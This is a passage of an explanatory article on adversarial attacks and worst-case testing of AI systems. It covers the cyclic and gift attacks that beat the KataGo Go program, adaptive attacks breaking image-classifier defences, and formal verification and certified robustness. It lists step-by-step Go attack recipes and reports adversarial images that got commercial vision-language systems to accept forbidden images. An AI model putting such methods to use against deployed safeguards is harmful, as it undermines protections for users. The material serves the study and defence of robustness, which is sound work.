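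A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. In a straight chain with 5 liberties, the total correctly reaches 5 at the far end. A ring has no end, so the total can keep going around and count the same liberties again, giving 10 and then 15. The ring then appears to have far more liberties than it does, so defending it seems unnecessary.

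A correct method would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and ordinary games almost never require it. Wu estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, and said that when one appears in a top professional game, it usually makes the Go news. When KataGo plays itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither is likely to attack one. As with the networks in the sphere experiments, errors that typical inputs almost never reveal add very little to the training loss.

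Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident that this was roughly right. His best evidence is that KataGo's misjudgement usually disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but left the rest of the fight much the same. In the post, he also doubted that this could be the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems with enclosed liberties. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal values on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The values were fairly similar up to layer 25 and then diverged sharply in a few places in layer 26. This shows where in the network the ring begins to make a difference, but not that the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes.

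### Novices beat the program that beats KataGo

Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with black and 65.5 with white, according to *Human games*, another page on the project's website. The team also let the public play the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice level.

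The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary. Against humans, the adversary predicted its opponents' replies with KataGo's policy network, which must have been a handicap. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have changed much, because the attack often fails even against other versions of KataGo.

Ordinary ratings cannot describe such a circle. The Elo system, which chess and Go players use, gives each player a single number. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the system predicts that they will win with probability

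1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Wang and colleagues rated KataGo with 512 visits at about 4,500 on a scale where the best human was rated 3,845. That gap implies that KataGo would win about 98 per cent of games against that player. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games against an even stronger setting of KataGo, so it would need a rating above 5,100 on the same scale. Novices beat the adversary, so they would need even higher ratings.

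Testers therefore cannot assume that a program that beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. The estimate of KataGo's strength depends on this assumption. It comes from a chain of matches between programs, which starts from a series in which another program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 games against top professionals.

The strong claim is hard to defend in KataGo's case. KataGo only plays Go, and it had played tens of millions of games against itself. Go enthusiasts and professionals had also trained with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them. A defender could reply that nobody was looking for such a flaw in all these games, but they would then be conceding that a long record of success against ordinary opponents does not show how badly a system could do in the worst case.

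### Other programs and a human attacker

Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. The adversary won a few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, both at settings strong enough to beat KataGo with 128 visits more often than not. It did so even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. In the games it won, it again captured a ring. Wu tested positions on both programs and a third, MiniGo, and found that all three badly misjudged rings. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may have lost less often than KataGo simply because the adversary had never trained against them.

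Timbers and colleagues used a training method similar to Wang and colleagues' against a copy of AlphaZero, an earlier program that also learned by self-play. Their adversary won 90 per cent of games when the copy played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits. It is unclear whether both groups found the same weakness.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, carried out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. His method was roughly this:

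1. Build a small group in an area where the program is strong, and let the program surround it.
2. Loosely surround the stones that are doing the surrounding, which now form a ring.
3. Fill the ring's liberties, and cut off its escape before the program starts to defend it.
4. Hold enough of the rest of the board along the way for the capture to decide the game.

He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, a setting at which top professionals normally lose. He also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and 14 of 15 against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. In the one game he lost to that version, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

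Pelrine then gave the same program a nine-stone handicap and still won. In Go, a handicap lets the weaker player start with extra stones on the board. A professional given nine would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine is a strong player by everyday standards. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about 6 dan amateur, comparable to an international master in chess, and warns that most readers could not repeat his wins. The attacker needs enough skill to manage a complicated fight and keep count of the score, but far less than it takes to beat KataGo in the ordinary way, which even the best professionals almost never do. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

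### How the best human does by ordinary means

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The match gives an idea of how strong KataGo is against someone who simply tries to play well.

Shin Jin-seo lost the first game. The Chinese newspaper report *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026) says that KataGo's unusual second move upset his preparation and that a slight error at move 90 then led to his loss. He won the second game by 4.5 points, which *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) called the first win by any player over KataGo in an official game. He won the third by 11.5 points and took the match 2 to 1.

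The two-stone handicap gave Shin Jin-seo an 18.5-point lead at the start of the deciding game and an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The time limits also favoured him. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking. In the games he won, he planned to avoid fights and hold on to his lead.

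So the best player in the world needed two extra stones to win by ordinary means, whereas an amateur using the cyclic attack had won after giving away nine. The comparison is rough because Pelrine played an older version on different hardware, and KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022. But the eleven-stone gap is large enough to show that knowing about one flaw helped more than the skill that separates a good amateur from the world number one.

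A month later Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now more or less beat the best programs (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He said the trick was to "play the idiot" with chaotic moves that drag the program along until it collapses. He said people first used very weak programs to do this, then found that humans could do it too, even when they gave the program nine stones. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this in 2017.

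These are one player's remarks, and the report of them includes no game records and doesn't specify which version he meant. They fit Pelrine's results well, but senseless play doesn't always work. Wang and colleagues tried four simple strategies of that kind against KataGo: random moves, random moves near the edge, a spiral, and mirroring the opponent's moves. None worked well once KataGo made at least four visits per move. The cyclic adversary's moves look just as pointless to a Go player, but they build a specific trap.

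### Is "superhuman" still the right word?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses match results to argue that the strongest programs are not superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat them, however well the programs do against everyone else.

One commenter objected that a computer had done the real work by finding the strategy, with millions of queries and up to 14 per cent of KataGo's own training budget, and that Pelrine had only carried it out. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody says the computer won the game. Pelrine could not have memorised the adversary's moves, because each game went differently. He had to understand an idea and apply it to new positions, as he would have with advice from a human teacher.

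It is also unclear whether any player could pass such a test. If someone could freeze a copy of the world champion and train an adversary against it over a million games, the adversary might well find a weakness in the champion too. The post's author expected that it would, but thought only another very strong player could exploit it. Nobody can run this experiment. Whatever its result, a champion who lost a large ring this way would be on guard in the next game, whereas a fixed program can lose the same way repeatedly.

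"Superhuman" is best used to describe average-case performance. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who try to play good Go, and the handicap that Shin needed supports this. But an opponent who knew its weakness could beat the version that Wang and colleagues attacked.

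## Does finding attacks and training against them remove the weakness?

Once researchers know how to make a system fail, the obvious fix is to train it on those failures. Developers of image classifiers have done this for about a decade, and KataGo's developer began doing so in December 2022.

### Training on the worst change to each image

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the model with the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. In symbols, the developer wants

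min over θ of Σ *p*(*x*) · max over δ of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*(*x*)),

where θ stands for the model's adjustable values and δ is any change that alters no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's.

In a made-up example, one model has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary images and 3 on attacked ones, while another has 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training favors the first model, while adversarial training favors the second despite its higher loss on ordinary images.

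Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, followed a common recipe for CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

1. Take a batch of training photographs and change each one at random, by at most 8 steps out of 255 per colour value.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current model to make the changes as damaging as possible within that limit.
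3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the altered photographs, which keep their correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, and attack the newly adjusted model.

The attack has to start over each time the model changes, because alterations to an image that fooled the old version may not fool the new one. Each round of training therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust models also need more data, and the group's best network trained on 300 million computer-generated images.

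PGD does not always find the attack that maximizes the loss, so training reduces the loss only on the attacks PGD finds. Developers who use a one-step attack to save money sometimes get a network that withstands one-step attacks but collapses against attacks with several steps, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that one such method failed in half of its training runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded, and a small network reached a robust accuracy of about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10.

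### How robust image classifiers are in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust classifier on each of three image collections, next to the best ordinary classifier. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

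| Images | Largest change per colour value, out of 255 | Best ordinary classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Adversarial training clearly helps, since attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero on the same test. But an attacker can still change an adversarially trained network's answer on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and one who can choose the photograph will pick from that quarter.

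The robust classifiers also make more mistakes when nobody attacks them. Some of the gap in the table exists because the best ordinary classifiers use different designs. When Bunzel compared networks of exactly the same design, the robust ones had lower ordinary accuracy, by an average of about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. If faint patterns help a network label ordinary photographs, a network that has to ignore them will label fewer correctly.

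Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs and estimated human accuracy at around 90 per cent, which is better than the networks achieve. Most of the errors seem to occur because the attack changed what the image showed. About a tenth of the altered photographs no longer looked like their original labels, so a score of 100 per cent on this test would be meaningless. The study was small, and the comparison slightly favours people because the attack targeted a network rather than human eyesight.

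They also trained networks of many sizes to predict what more computing power would achieve. With the methods of 2024, robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the best graphics processors then available. Their own best network reached 74 per cent using a little over 10²¹ operations. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but it suggests that closing the gap will require better methods. Progress on the leaderboard has also been slow. Bunzel notes that its newest classifier dates from 2024.

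### Attacks designed against the defence

Many researchers have looked for defences that need less computation than adversarial training. Some defences clean up an image before classifying it, and others try to detect attacked images. They often score well at first because researchers test them with attacks designed for an undefended network.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the classifier. Changing a value by 1 usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero, PGD fails, and the defence appears to work. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient for the classifier alone and use it to choose which values to raise by 8. After rounding, about half of those values are 16 higher than they would have been, and the rest are the same. The average change is still 8, so the rounding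 makes PGD fail without removing the weakness.

An attack that takes the defence into account like this is called an adaptive attack. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) recount how such attacks broke a series of published defences. Athalye and colleagues (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust, and the group bypassed all seven. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then broke all thirteen defences they studied, which were published between 2018 and 2020, when researchers already knew about this problem.

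By 2025, researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that academics rarely regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so published attacks tend to cover many at once. A defence may therefore remain unbroken because nobody has seriously attacked it. Checking defences is also laborious. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 211 suitably varied papers that proposed defences and released code, but could get the code from only 46 to run after a few hours' work on each.

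They tested whether AI agents could do this checking. Their best agent broke 21 per cent of the real defences, and another broke 75 per cent of a set that teachers had rewritten as exercises. These agents used language models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

Adaptive attacks still cut reported robustness sharply in 2026, although researchers now often run them on their own defences. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) examines AAA-sine, a published defence that distorts the scores a classifier returns, so an attacker trying to lower them step by step moves in the wrong direction. The adaptive attack switches between lowering and raising the scores whenever progress stalls. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests simple ways to clean up pictures of web-shop pages for an AI shopping agent. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) proposes defending CLIP, a widely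 used model that matches pictures with text, by combining an edited version of the model with a detector of attacked images.

| Defence | Accuracy when the attack ignores the defence | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Backdoor as Probe | 39.6% | 27.2% |

The tasks differ, so the rows show the effect of adaptation and not which defence is best. The last defence still had some value, because without it the same adaptive attack reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.3 per cent. But accuracy with the defence depended on how the attacker balanced fooling the classifier against evading the detector. When the attack put ten times as much weight on evading the detector, accuracy rose again to 34.7 per cent. A tester who tried only that setting would have overestimated the defence.

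RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders for the same reason, and lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each classifier.

Large commercial systems also remain vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues ran plain PGD, an existing attack method, on publicly available models and sent the resulting images to commercial AI systems that answer questions about pictures. They made hundreds of attempts to get six such systems to misidentify people or accept forbidden images, and success rates ranged from 22 to 100 per cent, depending on the system and the task.

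Even a sound defence usually covers only the attacks its designers had in mind. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of provable defences, describes a cycle in which each defence counters particular attacks and attackers then switch to others it does not cover.

### Teaching KataGo about rings

This cycle of attacks and defenses looks easier to end in Go than in image classification. To be robust, an image classifier may have to ignore patterns that help it with ordinary photographs, but nothing about Go requires a strong player to be vulnerable. The attacker can only make legal moves, and a person can explain to a beginner how to defend against the cyclic attack.

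In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the attack. The team included some of the researchers who discovered it, and trained its adversaries by the same method as the original study, with the same access to the victim's network.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already put the first defence into practice. From December 2022, he started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's games against itself from hand-made positions that contained a threatened ring, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. This was enough to stop the original cyclic adversary, which had won 97 per cent of its games against the 2022 version at 4,096 visits but won none against the December 2023 version.

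Tseng and colleagues then continued training a descendant of that adversary against the December 2023 version. It learned to build a slightly different ring and won up to 92 per cent of its games. Its win rate fell as KataGo searched more, to 65 per cent at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536.

They also trained an adversary from an early version that had not yet learned to capture rings, in the hope of finding something new. It found what they call the gift attack, which exploits a rule known as superko. This rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The attack works like this:

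1. The adversary builds a group inside KataGo's territory that is dead because it has only one safe empty point.
2. KataGo, for no good reason, plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones next to that group.
3. KataGo would now like to capture one stone back, but this would recreate an earlier position, so the superko rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses its next move to secure a second safe point, and the dead group comes back to life.

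*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. At move 344 KataGo made a gift that revived a dead group, and it lost the game after making another gift at move 366. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing.

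The gift adversary won 91 per cent of its games against this version of KataGo at 512 visits. The researchers consider this version superhuman at 64 visits. The adversary did much worse when KataGo searched more. Training the adversary took 6 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, neither attack was much of a threat, so Tseng and colleagues trained a third adversary against the May version. The table shows how often each adversary won.

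| Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Wins against the December 2023 version | Wins against the May 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 512 | 91% | 0% |
| Cyclic, retrained against the December version | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |
| Cyclic, retrained against the May version | 65,536 | 35% | 56% |

The third adversary makes a bigger ring than its predecessors. The researchers developed it by training an earlier cyclic adversary further. This extra training took 293 days of computation on a single graphics processor, less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo by then. The adversary's win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

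Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten KataGo with the original attack, also learned the new attacks. After more than 20 failed attempts, he beat the December 2023 version at 512 visits using the cyclic attack retrained against it. The big ring attack was easier, and he won with it at 4,096 visits on his third try. His gift attack worked only when KataGo played with almost no search. It failed at 256 and 512 visits because KataGo never made the gift.

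### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If training on one attack leaves room for the next, a developer could repeat the process until no attacks remain. Tseng and colleagues tried this, starting with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they first trained KataGo by having it play the latest adversary in 18 per cent of its games and itself in the rest. They then froze the improved KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it.

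With 256 visits per move, each new version of the defence soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and it could also beat the earlier adversaries. But it rarely won every game, even against opponents that play terribly by normal standards.

After nine rounds, the last adversary still won 59 per cent of its games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Training this adversary and all its predecessors took 26 per cent as much computation as training the final version. The adversary was still capturing rings. The shape of the small group inside the ring changed from round to round, but a person who could deal with one shape could deal with them all. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular shapes without learning the general idea.

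A real attacker would not have copies of the eight intermediate versions to practise on, so the researchers trained two more adversaries using only the final version. The first started from the early adversary that could not yet capture rings, but it learned a ring attack. It won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the victim. The second began each game by passing several times and won 91 per cent at the same setting. But at 4,096 visits, the first won only 4 per cent and the second 5 per cent.

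The repeated training also seems to have weakened KataGo somewhat in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 version won 66 per cent of its games against the final defended one.

### Replacing the network

Wu had suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because its convolutional network passes information mostly between neighbouring points. A vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, might avoid this mistake. Tseng and colleagues used one in a new Go program, which they trained entirely on games against itself.

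At 32,768 visits, the program played about as well as the best professionals. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, describes three test games against professionals at a higher setting. The program beat Yilun Yang and lost to Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated corner pattern. It won the rematch, in which Li had agreed to avoid that pattern.

Without extra training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against this program at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine also beat the program by capturing a ring. The new program had trained only briefly, and the adversary's total training had used more than four times as much computation, most of it for the original attack against KataGo.

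A Go program can therefore have this weakness without a convolutional network. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it, but they consider self-play a more likely cause. Two copies of the same program share blind spots, so they can learn a way of judging groups that works in all their games against each other but fails badly against other opponents.

This is an argument by elimination, since nobody in the study trained a strong Go program by another method. A lack of practice cannot fully explain the weakness, because the defended versions trained on a great many threatened rings and still failed when the ring looked slightly different. The researchers conclude that training needs both more varied examples and better generalisation from them. They suggest training against a population of different opponents, which has worked in some other games.

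### What would count as a robust Go program?

For image classifiers, researchers can define robustness by a limit on how much each pixel may change. Go has no natural equivalent, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three definitions.

A program has human robustness if it never makes a losing blunder that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. The test involves an imaginary observer who knows the future and can let such a person play some of the program's moves, without any hint about what is coming. The program fails if the person would consistently and deliberately turn a loss into a win. All the defended programs failed, because an amateur can beat the cyclic attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring.

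A system's training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games against it while using no more computation per move. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack shows only that this minimum is no higher than the computation the attacker used. Training a second copy of the victim would produce an opponent that wins half its games, so the minimum for a 50 per cent win rate cannot exceed the computation needed to train the victim.

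Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program overcomes an attack when given more time to search. The researchers tested each victim against an adversary and against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits, then compared the results. The defended programs needed more search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies. This is a poor result because amateurs can beat those adversaries.

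The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. The original adversary won 72 per cent of games against the undefended program at ten million visits, while the best attacks on the defended versions won 35 to 56 per cent at 65,536 visits. Some new attacks almost completely stopped working once the victim searched more. Training the defender against known attacks also took far less computation than training the attackers, at 282 processor-days over the nine rounds compared with 5,114. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, if researchers can find a faster way to generate them.

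For now, the attacker has the advantage of moving last, because the developer releases a fixed program and the attacker can train against it for as long as they like. The researchers suggest that a program that kept learning during use might keep up with attackers, but it would then no longer be the same software that the testers examined.

### What a failed search for attacks shows

Game theorists measure a player's worst case by its exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it compared with perfect play. Suppose two players take each colour equally often, so that two perfect players would each win half their games. The exploitability of a program π is then

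*E*(π) = max over all opponents *a* of (the share of games that *a* wins against π) − ½.

Nobody can compute this maximum for Go, because it covers every possible opponent, but any particular opponent gives a lower bound. If an adversary wins 97 per cent of its games, *E* is at least 0.47, and the highest possible value is 0.5. This bound holds no matter how anyone found the adversary, and later tests cannot overturn it for that version of the program.

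A failed attack does not show that a program's exploitability is low. When the original adversary lost every game to the defended KataGo, the result was compatible with any exploitability from 0 to 0.5. The retrained adversary's 92 per cent win rate then showed that it was at least 0.42. KataGo had not changed between the two tests, so the weakness was already there when the first adversary failed to exploit it.

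In rounds five, six and eight of the nine, the adversary's training stalled, and it won few games against the latest KataGo once the program searched a little. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that the defence was working, but the adversary from round nine beat all of those versions of KataGo, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries probably got stuck refining the first tactic that partly worked.

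A run of 10,000 random tests without a failure supports a definite bound on the failure rate, but thousands of hours of unsuccessful attack do not. The 3/*n* bound works because the tests are a fair sample of the inputs whose failure rate it limits. An attack search is not a fair sample of all possible attacks. It starts from particular places and follows a particular method, so running it longer will not reveal a weakness that the method cannot reach.

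A failed search for attacks is still useful evidence if the testers report how hard they tried. They can say, for example, that no adversary trained by a certain method, with up to a tenth of the victim's computation, won more than 5 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. A buyer can infer that attackers with similar methods and amounts of computation will probably struggle, but an attacker who has a better method or starts from somebody else's successful adversary may still succeed.

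## When can every possible input be checked?

For some narrow systems, testers can check every possible input, which can rule out failures that a search for attacks might miss. This is the strongest reply a defender of testing can give to the failures of Go programs and image classifiers. Those systems have far more inputs than anyone could check, but some useful systems have few enough, as noughts and crosses does.

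### Solving checkers

Checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. They also found a strategy that never loses from the normal starting position. If a draw counts as half a win, a program that follows this strategy has an exploitability of 0. Nobody has proved a similar result for a Go program.

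Researchers analyzed checkers from both ends of the game. Starting from the end, they computed the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. No move adds a piece, so each position leads only to others with the same number of pieces or fewer. The finished table covers 39 trillion positions and takes up 237 gigabytes.

They also searched forward from the start of the game until each line of play reached the table. To prove that a player can avoid losing, the search has to consider every move the opponent might make, but it needs only one good reply to each. With eight possible moves at every turn, ten turns give about a billion lines of play, but in the best case the search examines only about 33,000 (8⁵) of them. The whole forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions. The project ran from 1989 to 2007, with a break of about five years. Schaeffer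 (2007) called the project naive, given the computers available when it started.

The table contains only about one in 13 million checkers positions. The proof covers every game that can arise when the program makes its own moves from the start, which is enough for a normal game. It does not cover a 20-piece position that someone sets up by hand and that the program's strategy would never reach.

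Chess players have similar tables for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A program that uses them plays those endings perfectly. But a game starts with 32 pieces, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions in total. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, so even a shortcut that halved the exponent would leave about 10⁸⁵ positions to check.

### An aircraft system with five inputs

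The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which might have been too large for certified aircraft hardware. They then tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes in total.

Each network takes in five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction it is in, the direction it is heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height determine which of the 45 networks to use. That network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

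Even with only five inputs, there are too many combinations to try them all. If each input is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues therefore developed a program that can prove a property for a whole range of inputs at once, and tried it on ten properties (*Reluplex*, 2017).

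| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Two properties: with an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
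| With a large difference in height, the advice is never a strong turn | Out of time on the one network checked |
| With a large difference in height, after a "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the one network checked |
| Four properties: the advice is consistent within a particular range of inputs | Each proved for one network |

The 35 violations were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may do so again even when the intruder is far away. The "weak left" violation was a real error, because the network's advice differed from that of the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already revealed this difference, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

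Proving the property about distant intruders for 41 networks took 110 hours. Katz and colleagues also proved that small changes to certain inputs could not alter the advice, but they could prove this for all inputs at once only on smaller networks.

The methods have since become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 186 checks of the same ten properties, each limited to 116 seconds. Three programs settled all of them, including those that had run out of time in 2017. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

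### How a proof covers a whole range of inputs

Each internal unit of an ACAS Xu network computes a weighted sum, *z*, and replaces it with 0 if it is negative. The second step, max(0, *z*), is called a ReLU. Its graph consists of two straight lines, so we can reason about each line separately.

Take an invented network with one input *x* between −1 and 1. It has two units, which compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and its output is their sum. A verification program could prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 as follows:

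1. State the property. The allowed inputs run from −1 to 1, and a violation is any output above 1.5.
2. Pass bounds through the layers. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are too loose to rule out a violation.
3. Split the problem into cases. If *x* is positive or zero, the first unit equals *x* and the second is 0, so the output is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1, so the output is again at most 1.
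4. Combine the cases. The property holds in both, so it holds for every input in the range.

If a case remained undecided, the program would split another unit. If it found an actual input that gave an output above 1.5, it would report that input as a counterexample.

The bounds in step 2 are loose because they are computed as if both units could equal 1 at once, which no input makes possible. Better programs track how each unit depends on the input, which tightens the bounds and reduces the need to split. The best programs in the 2026 competition combine such bounds with case-splitting and run on graphics processors. Katz and colleagues combined case-splitting with the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities.

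Checking a network with *n* ReLUs may require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method guaranteed to be fast on every network. But most cases never arise in practice. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs into cases often settled all the others.

### How large a network can these programs handle?

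Eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems in the 2025 round of the annual verification competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition had 30 sets and 13 programs, and its networks ranged from about 100 adjustable values to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182.

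The largest network was VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 150,528 inputs. The winning program proved all 18 properties the organisers set for it, but each covered only limited changes to one photograph, sometimes to a single pixel. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 adjustable values each, the same program completed only 123 of 200 checks. The difficulty therefore depends on the range of inputs and the kind of network as well as the network's size.

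Another set of problems used three networks with a narrow task, recognising road signs. Two of them were right on more than 95 per cent of German test images, the best on 96.45 per cent, but verification mostly confirmed that the networks were vulnerable. The organisers picked images at random and asked whether changes of various sizes could alter a network's answer. In 45 checks, no program proved that a network would keep its answer, and the winning program found changes that altered it in 36.

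### Certificates from random noise

Another kind of certificate does not require any analysis of the network's internal values. Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into a new one that adds noise to the image and takes a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add different random noise to each. The noise for every colour value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.
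2. Run the ordinary classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can change the image without changing the result of the vote. Suppose the ordinary classifier gives the top label to a noisy copy with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half. Then the smoothed answer is the same for every image within a distance of

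*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is again the point on the bell curve with a probability of *p* below it. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33, so *R* is 1.16.

The proof considers what an attacker's change does to the noisy copies. A change of length *r* shifts the whole cloud of copies by *r*. For a given *p*, the most damaging arrangement of errors lies beyond a flat boundary at right angles to this shift, much like the flat error region in the earlier Gaussian example. In that worst case, the probability of the original label falls from *p* to

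Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the original label still has a probability of at least 90 per cent after a change of length 0.5. At a length of 1.16, its probability can fall to one half, and another label may replace it. The argument requires no assumptions about the classifier, so it works for a network of any size.

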